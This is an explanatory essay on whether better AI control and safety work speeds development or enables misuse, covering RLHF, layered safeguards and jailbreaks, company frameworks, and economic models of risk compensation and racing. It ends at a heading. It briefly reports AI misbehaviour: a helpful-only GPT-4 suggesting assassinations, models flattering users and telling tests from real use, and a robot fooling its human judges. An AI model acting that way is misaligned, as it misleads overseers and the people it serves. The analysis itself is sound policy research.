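# How confidence in controlling AI systems affects development pace and misuse risk

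## The two questions and the terms they need

Control over an AI system is the ability to make it do what its operator wants and to stop it when it does not. AI companies work on control because a system that ignores instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell. Two claims challenge the expectation that better control makes AI safer. The first is that better control, or mere belief in it, leads developers to move faster or accept more danger, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. The second is that the techniques that make AI obedient will make it useful to whoever gives the orders, including people who want to do harm.

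People often make the two claims together, but either could be true without the other. The claim about speed depends on confidence in control, which is how likely decision-makers think it is that a system will stay under control, whether or not they are right. A control technique that doesn't work could speed them up as much as one that does, if they trusted it. The claim about bad aims doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. Even if a system obeys perfectly and its builders know exactly how obedient it is, a dictator who owns it gets more out of it than out of an unreliable one. Honest testing would help against overconfidence but wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse.

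"Speed" also covers two quantities that can change independently. One is pace, which is how fast developers raise capabilities (what a system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it) and release systems. The other is how far they go before stopping. A developer could slow down to build a safeguard and then, because it has the safeguard, build something it would not have risked building without one.

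### How a language model learns to obey and to refuse

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, known as weights. During pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from an international team of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and computer code but only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may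 produce more questions in the same style.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the human judge.

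This procedure doesn't specify what the judges should prefer. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that RLHF has made models better at summarising text and also more likely to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Nathan Labenz, who tested the version in between, found that it tried to satisfy any request "no matter how deranged or heinous". When Labenz posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version.

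Developers still make such models for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of test results published with the model in September, mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers used an earlier snapshot of that version in much of the testing related to biological weapons, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have answered.

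Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what a given person or group wants. The principal is the person or group whose wishes developers build the system to follow. For a commercial chatbot, the principal is mostly the developer, since companies limit what their chatbots will do for users. Guest and colleagues therefore define alignment by what the developer wants. The choice of principal matters a good deal for misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause. If a user wants help with a biological weapon and the developer does not want to give it, a better-aligned chatbot is more likely to refuse, but if the developer has bad aims, better alignment makes misuse worse.

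RLHF also has a weakness that affects confidence. People reward what looks good to them, so training can improve the appearance of a model's answers more than their quality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models trained this way sometimes flatter the user, and some answers are too hard for the human judges to check. One of its examples is whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor would need time to assess the model's answer.

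### Safeguards

A safeguard is any training, filter, monitoring or access rule that developers use to prevent harm from an AI system. Some safeguards train the model itself, for example to refuse requests, but many others operate outside it. Anthropic (2023) set rules for its own conduct in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised repeatedly since. In October 2024, the policy described a plan with four layers of safeguards. Access rules would differ between ordinary and vetted users. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, would screen prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would check the traffic afterwards. Staff would also have a procedure for closing newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or splitting up a request to get past the safeguards. The reasoning is that a request that gets past one layer may still be stopped by the next.

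When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as being about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted. Both versions have the same weights, but the risk each poses depends on the safeguards around it and who has access.

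How well such layers hold depends partly on who is attacking. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of requests, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly. Safeguards across the industry as a whole look weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and says that attack success rates have fallen but remain fairly high. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, are even harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

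### Who decides

The companies mostly decide for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a powerful new model needs, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The same group assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it. At its highest risk level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The decision to continue training can therefore depend on a judgement about safety, as the decision to release does.

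Anthropic must explain in its published Risk Reports why it continues to develop and release models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an additional requirement when the company goes ahead partly because its own models add little to a danger that already exists across the industry. In that case, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the directors. Anthropic also states that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to.

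Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this general type in 2025. Most of their contents are voluntary, though the European Union, South Korea and California have begun to write some of them into law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Governments can also intervene directly. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive from the US government, and later restored it. But usually the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the company that will earn money from it.

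### Actual risk and believed risk

A new safety technique changes the actual risk, meaning how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It also changes the believed risk, because people see the test results or hear that somebody has dealt with the problem. Developers can base their decisions about what to build and release only on the believed risk, since nobody can look up the actual risk. Those decisions then affect how much harm occurs.

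The release of Fable 5 shows these links. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first model of that class only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It said it hoped to release such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By June, it judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and released Fable 5. Both the safeguards and the company's opinion of them had changed since April, but outsiders can't easily tell how closely the change in opinion followed the change in safeguards.

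Belief can also move while the system stays as it was. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" where it had previously written "very low". The reason it gave was greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were evidence about models that already existed; they did not make the models any worse. (The company released the new model all the same.)

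People's beliefs about how well they can control AI systems do not seem to match the facts very closely. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that a model had not crossed the company's danger threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out now requires assessments "more subjective than we would like".

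Because belief and fact can differ, it matters a lot which of three situations a developer is in. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. It can occur in all three situations, with quite different results. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer adds a filter against dangerous requests and, because of the filter, lets four times as many people use the model, and that dangerous requests grow in proportion to the number of users.

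Suppose the filter stops nine in ten dangerous requests and the developer knows this. With four times as much use, harm is 4 × 0.1, or 0.4 of its old level, so wider use offsets only part of the safety gain. The developer could have expanded use enough to raise total harm, but it would have done so knowingly. Whether it wants to do that depends largely on who bears the harm.

If the filter stops only half of the requests while the developer still believes it stops nine out of ten, the gain is real but overestimated. The developer expects harm of 0.4 but gets 4 × 0.5 = 2, double the old harm. To reach 0.4 with this filter, it would have needed to cut its original user base by a fifth.

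Finally, the filter may stop nothing. It then adds only confidence, and harm rises fourfold, as much as use does. Training on human judgement can create such false confidence. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's judgements of its attempts. Instead, it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled people into thinking it was grasping. Anyone relying on those judgements would have grown more confident in a robot that had not learned the task.

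Better measurement helps when a developer is wrong about the risk. If the developer sees the risk correctly and accepts it on other people's behalf, only a change in its incentives or in the rules will stop it.

### Four ways alignment work can raise risk

Guest and colleagues wrote for governments, foundations and other public-interest bodies that might pay for alignment research, and they warn of four ways in which such research could backfire:

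- Capabilities may advance more than safeguards do, for instance because a better-behaved product earns more money and the money pays for training the next, more powerful one.
- Decision-makers or the public may get a false sense of security about one system or about AI in general.
- A partial improvement may make a system safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it while it is still too dangerous for society.
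- A system that obeys a malicious principal becomes more harmful the better it obeys.

Only the last of these problems concerns obedience to people with bad aims. The other three concern what developers then build or release, and they differ in what people must believe for them to occur. A false sense of security requires someone to be mistaken. A release that suits the developer but not society can happen even when everyone is well informed, and Guest and colleagues treat it as an instance of risk compensation. Higher revenue is enough to speed up progress in capabilities, whatever people believe about safety, although Guest and colleagues add that developers will feel comfortable using a safer system in a wider range of cases. They put faster progress first and the malicious principal last in a rough ordering by expected harm, but say they have not tried to rank the four problems rigorously.

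Despite these concerns, they call alignment research extremely valuable because it makes accidents less likely and helps systems refuse users the developer does not want to help. They recommend funding the work that reduces large risks the most relative to how much more useful it makes the product, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. They expect public support for alignment to be "highly beneficial" if funders and governments manage the four problems.

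That is the considered judgement of three analysts. It does not rest on an estimate of the size of either effect, and it depends heavily on the condition after "if". The management they have in mind includes outside auditors who check alignment claims, licences that let a regulator block a release, and limits on who can obtain the weights of the most powerful models. Little of that was firmly in place by early 2026. Standardised external audits did not exist, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed their own frameworks.

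## Theory: how one developer responds to better safety

Guest and colleagues do not quantify the ways safety work could backfire. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell models the easiest case to quantify, a single developer with no rivals. People outside the company do the safety work first, and the developer then decides, on its own judgement alone, what to build and release. Trammell aims to show what would make the effect large or small in any field, and says he has no firm view on whether it is large for AI.

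### How far the developer goes

Write S for the amount of safety work and C for capabilities, which here covers both how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The developer chooses C once. The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If C is zero, survival is certain. Raising C lowers P, and more safety work makes P fall more slowly.

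Trammell measures C by its value to the developer. Catastrophe is worth zero and life without AI is worth k, so k is how much better the developer thinks life without AI is than catastrophe. A developer that survives gets C + k, so its expected payoff is P × (C + k).

A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by the proportion 1/(C + k) per unit of C, and cuts the probability of survival by the proportion 1/S per unit. The developer should keep raising C as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stop where C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k. (Setting the derivative of the expected payoff to zero gives the same answer.) If S is smaller than k, the developer does best to build nothing.

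If k = 1 and S = 2, the developer picks C = 1, and the probability of survival is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Its expected payoff is 0.61 × 2 = 1.21, against 1 for building nothing and 1.10 for going on to C = 2. Doubling the safety work to S = 4 would raise the probability of survival to 0.78 if the developer left C at 1. But its best choice is now C = 3, which lowers that probability to 0.47. The developer is still better off, because its expected payoff rises to 1.89 even though catastrophe has become more likely.

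Traffic researchers have a convenient measure for this kind of response. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. If f is zero, people don't respond. Between 0 and −1, compensation is partial and some of the safety gain remains. At −1 it is full and the gain disappears, and below −1 it is more than full, so the safety measure makes things worse. In the example, engineers would have expected survival to rise by 17 percentage points and it fell by 13, which makes f about −1.8. (Evans lists road-safety measures that seem to fall in every one of these ranges.)

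The range the model gives depends on k. With k = 0, the developer is indifferent between catastrophe and life without AI. It then sets C equal to S, so the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. With k = −1, the developer prefers catastrophe to life without AI. Doubling S from 2 to 4 then raises the chance of survival from 0.22 to 0.29, about a quarter of the gain there would be if C stayed the same. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, and in that case safety work lowers the chance of survival.

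### Safety work as a price cut

The developer with something to lose is the one that overreacts, which seems odd. One explanation is that safety work lets it add more capabilities for the same drop in the probability of survival. At S = 2, adding one unit of C lowers that probability by 39 percentage points. At S = 4, adding two units lowers it by the same amount.

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, by the economist David Henderson, compares greater safety to a lower price, since people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The effect is named after Sam Peltzman, who published a study of car safety rules in 1975. Henderson adds that people may not spend more in total when a price falls, because that depends on how strongly they react. The developer with k = 1 reacts very strongly. When AI becomes half as dangerous, this developer continues until C + k has doubled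 from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. A developer that values life without AI holds back a great deal while AI is dangerous, so it has a lot of room to expand when the danger falls.

Safety work can reduce how much capability a developer must give up for a given gain in the chance of survival, but only to a degree. At C = 0 survival is already certain, so safety work can't improve it. The benefit appears only once the developer builds something, and at first it has to grow as C grows. Trammell suggests making moderately capable systems, which developers will release anyway, much safer, without doing the same for highly capable systems that they are holding back out of fear. Trammell acknowledges that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems, so this is a consideration and not a rule.

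The formula for P also affects the size of this result, but seems to affect its direction less. One reader of the post objected that some useful applications of AI pose no threat of existential catastrophe, whereas under exp(−C/S) even the first small increase in C adds meaningful risk. Trammell replied with another formula, P = 1 − C²/S, in which the first increases add almost none. With k = 0, the developer's choice of C again exactly offsets the added safety, and survival stays at two thirds. With k = 1, safety work still backfires, but only slightly. Raising S from 5 to 16 moves the best C from 1 to 2 and lowers survival from 0.80 to 0.75.

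Henderson also points out that people who drive faster because their car is safer gain something, such as a shorter journey, that a count of deaths leaves out. The developer's payoff in the model likewise rises with S even when survival falls, so anyone who shares the developer's values and beliefs should welcome the safety work. Only people who put more weight on survival than the developer does would consider it a failure.

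### What further capabilities are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk a society should accept if it cares equally about all its members. In his model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk of extinction, and society chooses how many years to use it. The answer depends on how much people value a year of life. In the United States, that value is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, and society should stop using AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

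At a yearly risk of 2%, that ratio is 5. The value of life is already above it, so society should not start. At 1% the ratio is 10. If the value people get from consumption grows with its logarithm, society should then continue for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much. Halving the yearly risk therefore raises the total extinction risk that society should accept from zero to 33%. Jones says the yearly risks are made up for illustration.

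In the logarithmic case, Jones's result comes from the same equation as Trammell's, written in different symbols, so it is not independent support. The growth ratio corresponds to S, the starting value of life (6) to k, and the logarithm of the growth in consumption to C. Setting S = 10 and k = 6 gives C = 4 and a survival probability of exp(−0.4), or 0.67, which matches Jones's one-in-three risk. The agreement shows that a well-meaning society could respond in the same way as a company, but it doesn't add much evidence that either would.

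The result changes if even infinite consumption would bring people only finite satisfaction, a case Jones also considers. At a yearly risk of 1%, such people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Applying the same formula to lower yearly risks gives a total of just over 5% at 0.5% a year and less than 3% at 0.1%. As safety improves, the total risk they accept therefore rises at first and then falls.

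Trammell's model has the same shape once C has an upper limit, for example because the technology of the day allows no more or because going further would cost more than it earns. This is what happens with k = 1:

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival | C with a limit of 5 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
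| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 5 | 0.78 |

With the limit in place, survival falls to 0.43 at S = 6. After that the developer has no more capabilities to add, so all further safety work increases survival. But survival only returns to its S = 2 level at S = 10, after five times as much safety work. Trammell finds it implausible that the developer would suddenly stop responding, and expects that some small response would always remain.

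Trammell illustrates the two sides of this curve with drugs and planes. People use heroin much less than alcohol, presumably because heroin is so dangerous. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it would then kill more people than alcohol does. Airlines, by contrast, have little to gain from flying recklessly, so making planes safer mostly saves lives.

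Whether advanced AI is more like heroin or flying depends on what people expect from it. Jones finds that even when satisfaction from consumption has a limit, large risks become acceptable again if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the acceptable risk is tiny or large depending on how fast extra consumption loses value, and concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety even in the logarithmic case. But it takes the growth rate as given, so it doesn't consider that developers may respond to better safety by going further.

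### When the developer is wrong about safety

Now suppose the developer believes S is twice its true value. If the true S is 2, it acts as if S were 4 and picks C = 3. It expects to survive with a probability of 0.47, but the true probability is exp(−3/2), or 0.22. With accurate beliefs, it would have chosen C = 1 and survived with a probability of 0.61. Its expected payoff is 4 × exp(−3/2), or about 0.89, which is less than the 1 it would have received by building nothing. So overestimating S leaves the developer worse off even by its own standards, unlike responding to a real safety gain.

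More safety work doesn't help this developer while it keeps overestimating S by a factor of two. At a true S of 4, it picks C = 7 and survival drops to 0.17. Trammell shows that a constant proportional error never changes whether safety work helps or hurts. The developer responds more strongly when it overestimates how much each improvement adds, and less strongly when it underestimates this. Safety work whose effectiveness people underestimate is therefore preferable. The extreme case would be improving safety in secret, but a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it.

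Accurate testing can correct the error. At S = 2, it would raise the probability of survival from 0.22 to 0.61 without making the system any safer, a larger effect than most safety techniques could have in this model. But accurate testing can also lower survival. A developer that believes S is 2 when it is really 4 picks C = 1 and survives with a probability of 0.78. If tests correct its belief, it moves to C = 3 and the probability falls to 0.47, although the developer is better off by its own standards. The case for using testing to reduce catastrophe therefore depends partly on developers being overconfident more often than they are too cautious.

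### The dangerous valley

The developer in these examples counts the whole loss, by its own estimate. Real companies bear only part of the harm they might cause, which creates what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley, the range of risk in which a release is in the developer's interest but not society's.

In a simple example, a developer gains 10 from releasing a system, whatever happens afterwards, and would lose 50 in a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, releasing is worth 10 − 50p to the developer, which is positive as long as p is below 20%. Society gains 100 from the release and would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, so releasing is worth 100 − 10,000p to society, which is positive only if p is below 1%. The valley is the range between 1% and 20%, where releasing benefits the developer but harms society on average.

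At a 30% risk, the developer withholds the system out of self-interest, and society is safe. If an alignment technique lowers the risk to 10%, releasing the system becomes worth 5 to the developer, but society's expected loss is 900. If the technique lowered the risk to 0.5% instead, both would gain, society by 50. Alignment work can therefore harm society when it lowers the risk enough for the developer to gain from a release but not enough for society to gain too.

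The harm comes from crossing the 20% line. Once the developer has released the system, any further improvement helps. Cutting the risk from 10% to 2% is worth 800 to society, even though the system is still in the valley. The argument is therefore strongest against work that makes a dangerous system just safe enough to sell, and weak against work on systems that companies already sell.

A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. If the true risk is 30% but the developer thinks it is 15%, the developer goes ahead, at an expected loss to society of 2,900. Guest and colleagues add that the valley exists for anyone with influence over the decision, including regulators and a public that pressures companies. Training a very capable model may itself be dangerous, in which case the decision to start or continue training has its own valley.

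Either of two changes would close the gap in this example. If the developer had to bear a loss of 1,000 instead of 50, it would release only when the risk was below 1%, as society wishes. Reducing its gain from 10 to 0.5 would have the same effect. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that Guest and colleagues discuss, reduces developers' gains by having them redistribute profits above a very high threshold. Neither change requires anyone to do less safety work.

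### Whether there is restraint to lose

All of this assumes that fear of catastrophe is holding developers back. A reader who commented on Trammell's post doubted that it was, and thought it might never do so. If developers are already going as fast and as far as they can, better safety can't make them go further, so it simply lowers the risk. The lower right-hand part of the table shows this case, where C stays at 5 and survival keeps rising.

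Trammell largely agreed about 2024 but thought the situation had a good chance of changing. A developer has more to gain and more to lose from a system that would bring something close to utopia if it worked but poses a large risk of disaster. In the model, if S is 20 and new technology raises the limit on C from 5 to 50, the developer moves to C = 19 and survival drops from 0.78 to 0.39. Because the developer is now choosing to stay below the limit, further safety work would again lead it to raise C. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a tool for exploring the tradeoff between safety and performance with competing firms, reports a similar pattern. Safety gains help most where firms show no restraint, and small gains may backfire where firms show some.

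The objection has become weaker since 2024. Anthropic showed the relevant kind of restraint in April 2026, when it decided to keep a new class of AI model from the general public until it had better safeguards, and the release in June is what the theoretical model predicts. But this was one company delaying a release for a few months, which is much less restraint than leaving most of the possible capabilities unbuilt.

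Safety work also helps more than the basic model suggests, because developers take time to respond to it. In the example, S went from 2 to 4 and C from 1 to 3. Until the developer releases the more capable system, C is still 1 and survival is 0.78. If the developer has already committed to a C it can't change, safety work added afterwards keeps its full benefit. Trammell therefore recommends working where developers will take a long time to respond. The delay also makes the response hard to detect, because a researcher who sees no acceleration a month after publishing a safety technique can conclude very little from that.

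Another commenter thought the model misplaces the disagreement, because people who build AI and people who worry about it often want similar things but differ over how likely disaster is. Trammell expected some difference in values, for instance in how much weight people give to future generations, but accepted that disagreement about the facts could be the bigger cause. This changes the model's arithmetic less than one might expect, because a developer whose risk estimate is off by a constant factor still responds to safety work in the same direction. It does change the remedy, because better evidence can help correct factual mistakes but doesn't resolve differences in values.

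The first commenter also argued that much technical safety research, not only testing, helps people reach a shared understanding of the risks. If so, this research raises S, which may lead developers to go further, but it also corrects beliefs about S, which would hold developers back in an overconfident field. A model with a single developer and a single number for safety can't show which effect is larger.

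### Fixed budgets and fixed rules

The developer in Trammell's model reconsiders all its choices whenever safety improves, but companies may behave more simply. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want less risk can then either increase this "safety budget" or find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

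How a company responds to better safety methods depends heavily on what it holds fixed. Suppose it accepts at most a 20% slowdown for safety, and a monitoring method that halves the risk slows it by that much. Researchers then find a way to run the method with only a 10% slowdown. If the company keeps the total slowdown at 20%, it uses the other 10% for further safeguards, and the risk falls below half its original level, with no risk compensation. If it instead holds the acceptable level of risk fixed, it leaves the risk at half and develops faster. Trammell's developer with k = 1 might respond to the smaller slowdown by accepting more risk than before.

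Redwood Research gives two reasons why a budget might exist. A developer may share the safety advocates' values and beliefs but be in a hurry, for example because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Or it may care much less about the risk and make limited concessions, perhaps because valuable employees could otherwise leave. A budget that comes from such bargaining is more likely to stay fixed when safety becomes easier to achieve, though it could shrink if the employees came to believe the problem had been solved. The hurried developer keeps weighing safety against usefulness, so it could use part of a safety gain to move faster.

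Contrary to the usual worry, the same account implies that a developer should be willing to spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, if each further gain in capability helps it less than the last. This effect is weakened because advances spread to competitors through products, hiring and conversation.

The budget model fails when the pressure for safety comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then chooses whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little about the actual danger. Redwood Research is also sceptical of laws that would limit the yearly risk of AI takeover, because it expects the risk assessments to be inaccurate. If such measures reassure the company as well as the people pressing it, they raise the believed S without changing the true S, which is the same change that lowered survival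 from 0.61 to 0.22.

Rules can also determine whether a safety gain turns into speed. Trammell's C measures how far a developer goes but not how long it takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds time. In its model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and nobody knows how productive the safety research will be. In a scenario built on forecasters' judgements, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

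If a regulator puts a ceiling on the monthly risk, the lab slows down just enough to stay under it, so better safety research mostly shortens the delay. The ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the regulator instead fixes the share of computing power for each use, the development dates stay the same however productive the research is, and better research lowers the risk. A ceiling therefore builds in risk compensation, up to a level the regulator has chosen, while fixed shares prevent it.

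Gan's figures also show the effect of confidence separately from that of actual safety. Suppose that the regulator wants to guarantee both the ceiling and a delay of no more than a year, and that safety research really is as productive as the scenario assumes. A regulator that can be sure of only 69% of that productivity has to demand a wide margin. Customers then lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. A regulator that is sure of the full figure can choose a plan under which customers lose only 4.1%, but the risk is 8%. The research is equally good in both cases, so the risk is higher because the confident regulator reduced the safety margin to benefit customers.

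Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety research can also increase risk, because they slow the lab down and it spends longer with each dangerous model along the way. If the safety research produces nothing, that extra time protects nobody, and in Gan's scenario the shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

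## Theory: how competing developers respond

Trammell's lone developer can wait without losing anything to a rival. In a race, waiting makes a developer less likely to finish first, so each has a reason to give up safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of this problem. In the model, AI developers compete to finish first, and each decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The more valuable it is to finish first, the weaker the incentive to be careful.

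A made-up example shows why rivals cut back on safety even when all of them fear a disaster. Two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a developer gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster. A careful developer's system has a 95% chance of being safe, and a careless developer's has a 70% chance. If both take the same care, each wins half the time. If only one is careless, it wins nine times out of ten. Two careful developers can each expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5, but either could expect 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 by becoming careless. The other could then expect only 9.5, so it would become careless too. Each can then expect 35, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 30%.

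If careless systems had been safe only 45% of the time, becoming careless would be worth 40.5, less than the 47.5 from staying careful. Two careful developers could then both stay careful, though they would need some trust, because a developer that expects its rival to be careless still does better by being careless too. A safety technique that raises the 45% to 70% removes the reason for restraint, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 30% as both developers become careless. Further improvement lowers the risk, but it returns to 5% only when careless systems are as safe as careful ones.

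### Making the riskiest version safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, work out a fuller version of this for two states that compete for a military or political advantage. Each state has a level of technical knowledge, from 1 to 3, which may rise by one level after each round. In each round, a state either waits or deploys any version of the technology its knowledge allows. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning, but the state understands its most capable version least, so that version carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster, which gives both states a reason to be patient.

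A disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs it an amount between 0 and 1 that the model calls enmity. Even bitter enemies would therefore rather lose than share a disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and deploying a version one step below a state's best carries a 5% risk. What happens then depends on the risk of deploying the best version:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys its best version before mastering the technology. Cutting the risk from 30% to 21% changes nothing, because nobody was running it.
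- Between about 17% and 20%, the states hold back while one is ahead but deploy their best versions if the laggard catches up.
- Below about 17%, both deploy their best versions at every stage.

As the technology gets safer, the total risk of disaster therefore jumps at 20% and again at 17%. Improvements lower the risk between these two points, and below 17% they lower it without further jumps because the states have already given up all restraint.

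Competition strengthens the response in two ways. First, when one state deploys a more capable version, the other faces pressure to do the same. Second, an accident by either state would hurt both, so each may deploy early to win before its rival causes one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* states that risk compensation will weaken or reverse safety improvements when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. The formal proof covers evenly matched states and requires the cautious version to be safe enough and its chance of working to lie in a middle range. The evidence for a race with a leader is numerical. Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues look at the one with the least risk, which assumes that the rivals coordinate on caution. The result also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe,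 and when there are more than two racers.

In the model, safety work backfires most easily when rivals are only mildly hostile. At an enmity of 0.6, states deploy their best versions at risks that would have deterred them at 0.3, so a safety improvement more often reaches technology that is already in use. Even so, more enmity never lowers the total risk. It also makes laggards dangerous. A state that has fallen behind will cut corners it wouldn't cut in a close race if losing is costly and its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pattern in a laboratory study.

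Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons. Major militaries have so far avoided these weapons, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial safety advance could persuade governments to use them while large risks remain. Researchers might therefore sometimes do better to hold back small safety findings until they add up to a large improvement, or to make a less powerful substitute safer. The second suggestion resembles Trammell's advice to work on moderately capable systems.

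### A breakthrough that everyone shares

Giving a safety technique to all competitors may not avoid the problem, even though nobody gains an edge. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app for exploring the tradeoff between safety and performance, describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

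The explanation uses a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough moves the curve outward, so a company could keep its old performance and be safer, or keep its old risk and perform better. Its rivals have the same choice, and it wants to beat them, so it takes some of the gain as performance, and competition can push it to take all of the gain that way and end up no safer than before.

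In a simple illustrative contest, which doesn't use the web app's formula, the cancellation is exact. Each of two firms chooses a performance level p and wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance. Each avoids causing a disaster with probability exp(−p/S), where S again stands for safety work, and a disaster at either firm destroys the prize for both. Each firm then does best at p = S/2. Doubling S from 2 to 4 therefore leads both firms to raise p from 1 to 2, and the probability that neither causes a disaster stays at 0.37. Each firm also still wins half the time, so neither benefits from the breakthrough, whereas Trammell's developer got something in return for the extra risk.

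The safety gain remains if companies have already reached a limit on performance, as it does with the upper limit on C in Trammell's model. If neither firm in the example can raise its performance above 1, doubling S raises the probability of avoiding disaster from 0.37 to 0.61. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety research might also lead to technologies that raise the performance limit, in which case companies would still offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than they would with no limit.

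In this model, a safety improvement can increase total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and one particular rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. This is a weaker claim than the reversal in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, even though Stafford, Trager and Dafoe helped develop both models. The difference may come from how the models describe technology. In the earlier example, states choose between a few separate versions of a technology, so a small improvement can cause a large jump from one version to another. When developers can adjust performance gradually, they seem more likely to offset a safety gain than to increase total risk.

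### How far rivals go before they stop

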